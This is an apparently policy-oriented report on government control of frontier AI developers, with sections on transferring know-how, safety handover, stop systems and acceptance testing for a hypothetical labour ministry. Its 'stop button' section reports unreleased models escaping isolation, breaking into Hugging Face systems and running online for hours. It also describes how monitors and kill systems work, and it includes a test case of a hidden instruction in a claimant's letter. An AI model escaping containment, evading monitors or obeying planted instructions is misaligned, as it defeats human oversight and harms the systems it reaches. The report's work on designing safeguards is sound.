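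Disobeying an order carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency block, which the court can grant within days. But a government can often get what it wants without issuing an order. By late February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work.

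When Hegseth made his threat, the act was due to expire at the end of September 2026. The government has used it since that date. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries on 8 October, and EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported a presidential memorandum of 22 October. This suggests that the act is still in force, presumably through another extension. But both cases involve spending and purchasing powers, so they do not confirm that Congress renewed the Title I power to compel on the same terms. An official who wants to use that power, or a company that receives an order under it, should check the current text first.

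### Shares, partnerships and seizure

Endrias and Rozenshtein described Hegseth's actions as closer to the start of a partial nationalisation than to a finding of supply-chain risk. Ownership would give the government more lasting control than an order, but how much control depends heavily on the form of ownership.

A minority stake gives the state the least. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for subsidies it had already promised, and got no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would bring in money if the company did well, but it would not give the state the model's weights, staff or authority over training. All four safety layers would stay where they were.

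The argument for government stakes in AI developers is mainly about who benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders has long argued that the gains from AI should go to workers and the public instead of a few billionaires, and public shareholdings are one way to do that. But they could weaken safety, because a government that earns more when a company sells more has a reason to regulate it less strictly.

A "golden share" gives a government a veto over particular decisions, however few shares it owns. The United States obtained one in 2025 when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, and can use it to block certain plant closures. In an AI company, a golden share could cover the release of a new model or the removal of a safeguard. The government would gain some authority over the developer's safety practices without holding the model's weights, and the developer's staff would still carry out the safety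 work. The veto's usefulness would depend largely on whether the officials holding it could understand the developer's test results.

A partnership leaves the company in private hands, and a contract sets out what each side provides. At Los Alamos, for example, the state received a working copy of o3 and some time from OpenAI's cleared researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that building the most advanced AI might have been better as a government project, but he considers nationalisation unlikely and favours close partnership. He has an obvious interest in favouring it, but partnership is also the arrangement most likely to keep all four layers if the contract covers each of them.

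The security expert Bruce Schneier favours public AI, meaning models that public bodies build and run as an alternative to commercial ones. Switzerland's Apertus is roughly what he has in mind. Building a public model gives the state complete control and avoids a fight with any company, but, as the Swiss results showed, the state must also write every safeguard from scratch and accept a model well behind the frontier.

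Full nationalisation would give the state the most: the weights, training code, test suites, logs and authority over all future training, along with the staff who agreed to stay. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned in March 2026 that AI companies were inviting nationalisation if they took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, though he did not recommend it. The best argument for nationalisation, which extends AFPI's, is that if AI becomes as important to national power as nuclear weapons, voters should control it through their government instead of leaving it to a handful of executives.

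In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued against a federal bailout for AI companies, saying that the country had at least five frontier developers and that others would replace one that failed. That also weakens the case for seizing a developer, because a government with that much choice seldom needs to. The Pentagon, for example, replaced most of its use of Claude within about six months.

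A president would probably need a new law to take over an AI developer. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition some property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The Fifth Amendment would also require fair compensation, which for a leading AI developer could be hundreds of billions of dollars.

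The strongest safety objection to a takeover is the loss of an outside check. The model's refusals and filters would be unchanged on the day of the takeover, and the safety team might stay. But the government would be writing its own usage policy and could change it at any time. The people with the power to stop a training run would report to the same government that wanted the model finished. A state-owned laboratory could not easily refuse to allow mass surveillance or take the dispute to court, as Anthropic could in 2026. Congress would therefore have to write the limits into law and give someone outside the laboratory the means to enforce them.

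### How China steers its companies

Most of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are private companies, and the Chinese state influences them without nationalising them. This weakens an argument sometimes made for nationalisation, that the United States must match China's control over its AI companies.

One way to compel a developer is regulation. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The state thus shapes both the safeguards trained into the model and the filters around it, without holding the weights.

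The Chinese state also takes small shareholdings in developers. A state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Local governments have also invested in Zhipu AI, now known as Z.AI. These stakes work much like golden shares, except that the companies cannot refuse the terms attached to them.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A Chinese agency could probably get a model, and the help of the engineers who built it, by asking, without a designation, an ultimatum or a purchase. But the state's influence has limits. Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other, and they have continued to want Nvidia's chips even as officials urged them to buy Chinese ones.

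The American government can also steer companies without owning them, by attaching conditions to contracts or restricting exports, as it did with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. The larger difference is that an American company can sue, and a judge can rule for it even when the government claims national security is at stake.

China's steering of AI developers is much better at putting political restrictions into models than at making government copies safe. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so an agency's internal copy could fall outside them. The copy would still have whatever refusals the company trained into the public version, many of which concern dissidents and party leaders, but the rules would not require anyone to add filters or test the copy before officials used it.

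## Moving the know-how

Through a purchase or a court order, a government can get a developer's weights, code and test suites within days. Looking after the model also takes skills that the developer's staff may never have written down, and staff who resign take those skills with them.

### What the files leave out

A competent team can run a model with the weights alone and start to change it with the training code, but it will have trouble when a change goes wrong. When the Swiss engineers training Apertus tried a less precise number format, the model's errors jumped and they had to switch back. A ministry's engineers with the same code would see the same jump, but they might suspect the data or a faulty chip first, and each wrong guess could waste days of expensive computing time.

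Even the leading AI companies find it hard to explain their own training results. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at one of them for a few years, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that staff often got a very good result nobody could explain, or had to investigate a disappointing run to find out what had happened.

Choosing the data is similar. AI Singapore's final recipe for mixing languages and code fits on one line. A team adding a different language would learn more from the mixtures that failed, and from whoever guessed that the final one was worth trying.

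Safety tests also have reasons behind them. Suppose a vendor's test suite contains 40 innocent questions about garden fertiliser because an earlier version of the model mistook them all for questions about bomb-making and refused to answer. An engineer who doesn't know this might delete them as padding, and the ministry's next version of the model could start refusing gardeners' questions without anyone noticing.

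Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or ...".

The line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves over time. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, describes physicists who had read every paper on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but often failed to build one without someone trained at Berkeley, where it was invented. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

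A full transfer of know-how would include records of what failed as well as what worked, and the tools used to monitor training runs for problems. Some staff would also have to move, at least for a while, and spend time working alongside the receiving engineers, because experts often realise what a beginner doesn't know only when the beginner makes a mistake.

### How later bomb programmes fared

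Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of states trying to reproduce another group's difficult work. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of the known programmes and the recollections of weapons designers. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the study, which gives these dates:

| Programme | What it had from an earlier one | Start | First successful test |
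|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description, but no veterans | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Veterans and what they remembered | 1947 | 1952 |
| Livermore, the second American laboratory | All of Los Alamos's documents, but few veterans | 1952 | 1955 |
| China | Some Soviet training and scraps of design data | about 1955 | 1964 |

The Soviet team tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from a diagram and description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the number of experiments. The information gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

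Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain the principle, but there were practical jobs, such as making crucibles for molten plutonium, that none of them had done. In 1944, planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff.

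Livermore is perhaps the closest parallel to a state laboratory that receives a company's files. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories were on bad terms, which sometimes made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in spring 1953, were embarrassing failures.

Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

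These dates can't show how much the missing know-how delayed each programme. Every programme except Livermore also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was a huge job. Britain had fewer resources than the Americans, and Livermore had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs. Some of the designers also had a reason to stress their own judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge these problems and still conclude that tacit knowledge played an important part. Dennis thinks that a lack of it slows a programme without stopping it, which fits the table, where every programme eventually succeeded.

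### Where the comparison with AI fails

A file of weights is very nearly a working model. A ministry with the right chips and software could be using its copy within the week it obtained the weights, whereas the Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry to turn a bomb design into a bomb. Missing know-how therefore does little harm at first. It starts to matter when the ministry retrains the model, has to explain a strange answer or needs a newer model to replace it.

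AI teams can also experiment much more cheaply. Full nuclear tests were rare and expensive, whereas AI Singapore could try several data mixtures in small runs before committing to one.

Mistakes are harder to notice in AI safety work than in nuclear testing, though. People seldom disagreed about whether a nuclear test had worked, but a language model can lose half its refusals and still write fluent answers, so a team can get the safety work badly wrong and see nothing unusual.

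The weapons laboratories had a similar problem from 1958, when a moratorium stopped nuclear tests for three years. Some senior staff left, and younger designers began to treat their computer simulations as the truth. After testing resumed, one test showed that the simulations had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the country's weapons. A ministry that inherits a safety test suite, but not the people who know when its results are misleading, could easily trust those results too much.

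### A scenario in which coercion drives out the staff

jhallard uses tacit knowledge to argue that a government could ruin a laboratory by forcing its hand. The essay is a former insider's thought experiment with invented details. It is useful for finding weak points, but it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

In the scenario, the government first gets access to an existing model on its own terms. Within three months the model has fallen behind its best competitors, and within a year it may be worse than what a capable hobbyist can run. The government then demands the newest model, finds that it has been trained to refuse some military tasks, and forces the company to train the refusals away. The staff comply but take twice as long as usual, because they stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves.

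Then three or four key people resign within a month. jhallard expects the first to be senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because they have strong convictions and enough money to leave, and the order interferes directly with their work. Their departure forces a reorganisation, investors get scared, and the eventual bailout brings government board members and more paperwork. The state ends up controlling a company that has lost its lead and whose model is increasingly outdated.

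The order of resignations matters most for safety. If alignment researchers resign first, the state keeps many of the people who make the model capable but loses those who can explain its safeguards. An overseer who looked only at total staff numbers could miss this.

Some of jhallard's assumptions are sound. Senior OpenAI staff did leave over safety to found Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also reports that constant movement between companies harms research, which depends on trust and institutional knowledge.

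Other parts of jhallard's argument look weaker. jhallard cites Meta, which hired leading researchers at enormous cost and still had not rejoined the top group. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, level with the two-month-older Claude Opus 4.6. A rich enough employer can apparently assemble a strong team, although few governments could match Meta's pay.

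The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not settle the matter either, because the government never forced the company to retrain Claude. Anthropic did face other pressure, but it still released new models in June and November.

### How quickly followers catch up

Estimates put competitors months behind the leading companies, but they should need years to catch up if those companies depended heavily on secret skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, which compares Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is an earlier analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute.

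| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

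The followers' progress extends beyond tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that know-how spreads when researchers gossip or change jobs, and when rivals work backwards from whatever becomes public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Luong (2026) adds in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, which helps them stay near the frontier with fewer chips.

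Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* casts doubt on whether the companies have much "secret sauce". Mertens and Thompson (2026) found that training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. This suggests that a state that wants a frontier model needs chips more than it needs the companies' secrets.

But a new government team might not catch up as fast. Z.AI and Moonshot have skilled staff who have already trained several models. Epoch AI notes that Z.AI and MiniMax also use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, so even they can't simply copy the leaders. Technique matters more for the smaller models that most governments can afford. Mertens and Thompson found that one company can train two models whose computing efficiency differs more than 40-fold.

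These lags also measure only capability. AISI reported that safeguards barely interfered when it tested the leading open-weight models on hacking. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only occasionally. A company has strong commercial reasons to work out how a competitor made its model good at coding, but much weaker reasons to work out how it made the model refuse reliably. Safety know-how may therefore spread more slowly than capability, and a state can't count on learning it from published models.

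The short lag supports jhallard's point about ageing and weakens the case for coercion. A government that won access to a model after eight months in court might by then be able to download one about as capable for free.

### What AI agents can carry

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some of the skill may no longer be only in people's heads. jhallard accepts that this could undermine the whole argument. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but it would be more like an ordinary defence contractor if 15 executives oversaw automated research instead. A government might therefore get control of a working laboratory by waiting until the research is automated.

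A ministry could already use agents to read inherited code, compare the logs of a failing run with those of earlier ones and suggest causes. This would build some tacit skill into standard tools, as happened with PCR. But an agent can draw only on what somebody recorded. If the developer never explained the fertiliser questions, the agent may give a plausible but wrong reason for them, and the ministry could not easily check it.

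The agents may also be out of date. An isolated network may lack the chips for the newest models, and the companies can use their best agents on their own research first. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else in the next few years.

### An order of work for a transfer

Governments have little experience of moving an AI laboratory's skills. In 2025, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, still listed how an American national project could bring in other AI developers as an open research question. The nuclear cases suggest a sensible order, which the invented labour ministry could follow when it trains its model in a second language:

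1. **Secondments.** The ministry sends engineers to the developer for several months, and some of the developer's staff then come to the ministry. The two sides first list every task and name someone who has actually done it, so that they don't repeat Britain's problem with the crucibles. The list should include the people who design the safety tests. They should be volunteers, since Livermore had access to all the documents and still suffered from poor relations with their authors.

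2. **Joint runs.** The two teams train a small version of the model together, with the developer's staff in charge. They then do a second run with the ministry's staff in charge and the developer's staff watching. For an adapted open-weight model, each run might take a few thousand chip-hours, which is cheap compared with the salaries.

3. **Recorded decisions.** During both runs, the ministry's engineers keep a log of each choice, the reason for it and the options that the team rejected. The developer's staff correct it every week. Newcomers should write this log because they notice what the experts forget to explain. An agent can draft the entries, but someone who was there has to check them.

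4. **A repeat run alone.** The ministry's team does the whole job again with only the records and tools. It compares the results with those of the joint runs, including the safety scores in both languages. The developer can also hand over the logs of an old run that failed, without the explanation, and ask the team to find the cause. Whenever the team has to phone for help, it has found a gap in the records.

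The ministry could hold back part of the payment until its team completes the repeat run, which would give the developer a reason to teach well. The ministry will also lose staff, probably to companies that pay more, so new engineers should do a run alone before they take over, even if the model hasn't changed.

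## Handing over the safety work

A ministry that can retrain its copy of a model still lacks the routines the developer uses to keep its own models safe. Some of these routines consist of documents, code or data, which the developer can send in an afternoon. Others depend on staff, whom the developer can lend temporarily. A few depend on someone having the authority to overrule colleagues, which only the receiving government can grant.

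### Thresholds and tests

Risk thresholds set out in advance how dangerous a model may become before its developer must act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A ministry can copy the document, but it has to find its own people for all three roles.

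It also needs different thresholds. OpenAI's second framework, written to meet legal requirements, counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A benefits assistant that wrongly told 30,000 people they were ineligible would do serious harm without coming near either figure. The ministry has to decide how many wrong answers or leaked files would make it switch the model off. It should also ask for revisions, since OpenAI was already rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

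Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone do things like carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A vendor can hand over the tests' questions, scoring code and past results if it trusts the ministry to keep them secret. The vendor's rule for when to run the tests is less useful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that developers tied their tests to growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. OpenAI retested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

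Those rules suit companies that keep building bigger models. None of them would have required new tests after Singapore's brief retraining of Qwen3-32B, although even light training can weaken a model's refusals. A ministry should rerun its tests after any change to the weights.

Outside red-teaming depends on people. The vendor can pass on its testers' reports, but those testers attacked the vendor's set-up, not the government's copy. Some governments already employ people who can do this work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that American and British government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's filters, before and after release, and that the company used the findings to strengthen them. A ministry in a country with such a team could ask it to attack the copy.

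### Filters, monitoring and incident reports

Filters are code, so they are easy to copy, but running them takes chips. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic now splits the job between two classifiers. The first uses little computing and screens every exchange, then passes only the suspicious ones to the second, which is more accurate but uses more computing.

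Someone also has to decide who may bypass the filters. Anthropic exempts some users from its own filters. In the labour ministry, fraud investigators would probably need an exemption for some of their questions, and an official would have to grant it, record it and withdraw it when an investigator changes jobs.

Monitoring requires even more resources. OpenAI's expanded system reads the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts and sends anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The company said the system needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At that rate, a ministry whose copy uses 50 chips would need another 10 for monitoring, plus staff to respond to the pages.

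A vendor can also look for misuse across many customers' accounts, which no single customer can do. An attack that other organisations suffered last month would look new to the ministry's staff, so the contract should require the vendor to provide regular summaries of attacks elsewhere.

A ministry can adopt a company's incident reporting routine almost unchanged. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and its safety group settles any disagreement, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company investigates failed safeguards even when no harm followed. The ministry would have to choose someone outside the AI project to receive the reports, and it should exchange reports with the vendor.

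### Protecting the weights and writing the safety case

The locks, access lists and network controls that protect the vendor's weights stay at the vendor's site when the agency receives its copy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require anyone who hosts, deploys or uses advanced models to secure the systems they control. By that principle, the agency is responsible for securing its copy from the day the files arrive. The vendor can still give the agency a security specification and inspect its site before delivery.

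Much of a safety case stops being true when a ministry runs its own copy of the model. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The ministry can reuse the vendor's evidence about how it trained and tested the model, but it has to write its own operational section because the original describes the vendor's machines and staff. For instance, a promise to stop a model within 35 seconds holds only on the research systems that OpenAI built to meet it.

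### A stop button that belongs to one company's machines

OpenAI built those systems after two failures. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models escaped from isolation during a test of hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On 20 September, another model, still in training, got through a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours in all (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Most of that time passed after the investigation began, so faster detection would hardly have helped.

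OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that now tracks and stops research jobs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and sends the job's ID to Control Room when it finds a serious problem. The next time that job requests output, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks the job's permission and refuses. A block can take up to 35 seconds to work because the engines briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse every request from the jobs it covers.

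The check is in the engines, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI could not simply hand the system over as a file, because the system depends on every job passing through the company's engines. It covers only research, and OpenAI's customer services have separate shutdown arrangements.

A ministry with one model can build a simpler system that routes all requests through a single gateway. The gateway checks for permission before it passes a request on, and refuses all requests if the check stops working. But if the gateway breaks on the day benefits are due, caseworkers lose their assistant, so the office must be able to work without it.

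OpenAI also reviews each model and its safeguards before each wider stage of use. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. OpenAI then tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it before employees use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The company runs more tests before public release, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

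The vendor's reviews do not cover the ministry's next steps. A trial with 20 caseworkers, a launch in every office and a connection to the payment system would each widen the model's use, so each needs its own review. Retraining the model in the second language takes the ministry back to something like the research stage, so the ministry should keep the new version isolated until it passes its tests.

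### A filter that needed the state's knowledge

Safety knowledge can also go from a government to a company. Developers have trouble judging which nuclear questions are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal harmful nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

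Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that after a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, which help to tell worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on example prompts from the agency and artificial ones it generated itself. There were more than 300 prompts in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each classification was right. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

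In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so:

share of harmful prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag about 3% of all harmless conversations.

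Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter, because conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running.

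Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports her argument that if Claude never learned nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her challenge is fair, and Anthropic's account gives no results from the NNSA's year of testing that would answer it. But even if Claude knows little, the classifier can still alert staff to someone looking for help with nuclear secrets.

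The partnership was vulnerable to politics. In March 2026 the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic on President Trump's orders, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. If such a partnership ends, the classifier keeps working, but the company loses the agency's help in updating the indicators.

A vendor could use the same method in the other direction. It could give a ministry artificial attacks that resemble the real ones, instead of logs that contain other customers' data. The ministry would still have to adjust any filter it received. At a weapons laboratory like Los Alamos, for example, the nuclear classifier would probably flag much of the legitimate work.

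### Seven features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the American government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The proposal takes no position on whether the government should do this. It recommends seven safety features:

- Reporting duties. Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Staff can also object anonymously through a representative.
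- Pause rules. Any technical worker can have a training run halted at once. A longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people.
- A board of technical experts. Congress gives it the legal power to approve or forbid large training runs and wider uses.
- Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the project's safety methods work, and a separate team estimates the danger at each stage.
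- A geopolitics division. It follows foreign projects and prepares for crises such as the theft of weights.
- A verification project. It develops ways to check that countries are keeping to any agreement that limits AI.
- A plan for automated research. The board limits what AI systems may do as they take over more of the project's work.

The list draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. Such interviews are a good way to collect ideas, but they cannot show that the ideas would work in an AI project.

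Some of the features have been used elsewhere. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews staff members' technical objections. In its first year, CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence messages, cut their delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The proposed board would have more power than OpenAI's safety group, whose advice management can reject. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before each major step, and the board could approve the step only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

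The pause rules are the most useful part for an ordinary agency. A worker who wants to pause the model contacts one designated person, who does not interact with the model while on duty, so it cannot manipulate them. The worker might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing, which should discourage sabotage and false alarms. The proposal also keeps the data centre off outside networks. This rules out a remote switch, so an isolated copy needs someone on site with the authority to stop it, and even the president would have to go through the designated person.

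### Would a state do this work better?

Governments have advantages over companies in this work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their weights. Governments also have secret knowledge of threats, as the nuclear classifier showed, and they face less commercial pressure. Anthropic's policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse described it in 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project could set its thresholds without worrying about domestic competitors.

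A government project would still have foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that it might accept some risk of catastrophe after inconclusive tests, for fear that an adversary would get ahead. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate the risk of misuse as low under an American national project and high if companies continue much as they do now. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risk of war as higher under the national project. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they suggest that government control solves some problems better than others.

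Secrecy makes outside checks harder. After the Hugging Face break-in, the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research produced their own reports on it, according to 日本時事新聞. A classified laboratory could not easily allow such reports. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Such measures may be effective, but other agencies cannot easily learn from them, and the public cannot judge them.

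Pressure to get the mission done can weaken safety work as much as pressure to sell does. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions on Claude and skipped steps in its own procedure for assessing risk. Government agencies already have channels for dissent, but fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using them.

A state is probably better than a company at guarding model weights, but worse at accepting bad news about its own model. The security advantage belongs mainly to places like the nuclear laboratories, which have guards and secrets that a labour ministry lacks. The difficulty with bad news is more widespread, but governments can do something about it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, and a small country could give its national auditor the same job.

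### A handover list for the labour ministry

The list below is for the hypothetical labour ministry after it has agreed to host the vendor's model. Each owner should be one named person with a deputy. The head of the benefits service writes the safety case because they know what the copy is for, but they have too much interest in keeping it running to be in charge of testing or stopping it.

| Item | The vendor supplies | The ministry supplies | Owner |
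|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Its framework, the reasons behind it and later revisions | Its own limits for wrong advice and leaked files | Deputy minister |
| Capability tests | Questions, scoring code and past results | A rerun in both languages after every change to the weights | Head of testing |
| Outside red-teaming | Earlier reports and someone to explain them | Testers from outside the project | Chief internal auditor |
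| Filters | Code, settings and artificial attack examples | Chips, new settings and a register of exempt users | Operations manager |
| Monitoring | Tools and regular summaries of attacks elsewhere | Extra chips and reviewers with permission to read claimants' files | Head of monitoring |
| Incident reports | Warning of any fault within a day | The same promise in return, and a confidential channel for staff | Head of complaints |
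| Protection of weights | A security specification and a site inspection | Locked machines and a short access list | Chief information security officer |
| Safety case | Evidence about training and testing | The argument for this use, on these machines | Head of the benefits service |
| Reviews before wider use | The tests from its own reviews | A panel that can refuse | Chair of the panel |
| Power to stop | Instructions for a safe shutdown | A gateway, a round-the-clock rota and written protection for whoever uses it | Duty officer |

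The ministry should practise stopping the copy before it has to. The State Department runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a CRITIC message in under ten minutes. The ministry could hold an unannounced drill on a day when benefits are due. The duty officer would stop the copy, and the caseworkers would carry on without it until the review panel allowed a restart.

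## Testing whether the safeguards survived

The labour ministry's review panel needs evidence that the safeguards survived before it lets caseworkers use the copy. Most of that evidence can come from an acceptance test, a fixed set of checks that the copy must pass before launch. The test should use the same cases on the developer's original and the copy. If the copy refuses 93% of forbidden requests, the panel can't tell whether the safeguards have weakened without knowing whether the original refuses 90% or 99%.

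Often nobody has published a safety test result for the original model. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have run other tests privately, but a ministry that adapts one of these models, as Singapore did with Qwen, will probably have to run its own tests on the original before changing anything.

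### Setting up the comparison

The ministry first writes down the permitted and forbidden uses, precisely enough that two caseworkers would sort the same request the same way. A ban on "help with fraud" is too vague, because some of the staff investigate fraud. The rule could instead let the copy explain how inspectors spot a forged payslip but forbid it to write one. Staff then turn the rules into test cases covering four things:

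| What to measure | Example of a case | What counts against the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A request for a forged payslip, worded plainly and then in disguise | It answers more of these than the original |
| Wrongful refusals | A caseworker's question about violence in a claimant's home | It refuses more of these than the original |
| Resistance to hostile instructions | A claimant's letter with a hidden order to approve the claim | It obeys more often than the original |
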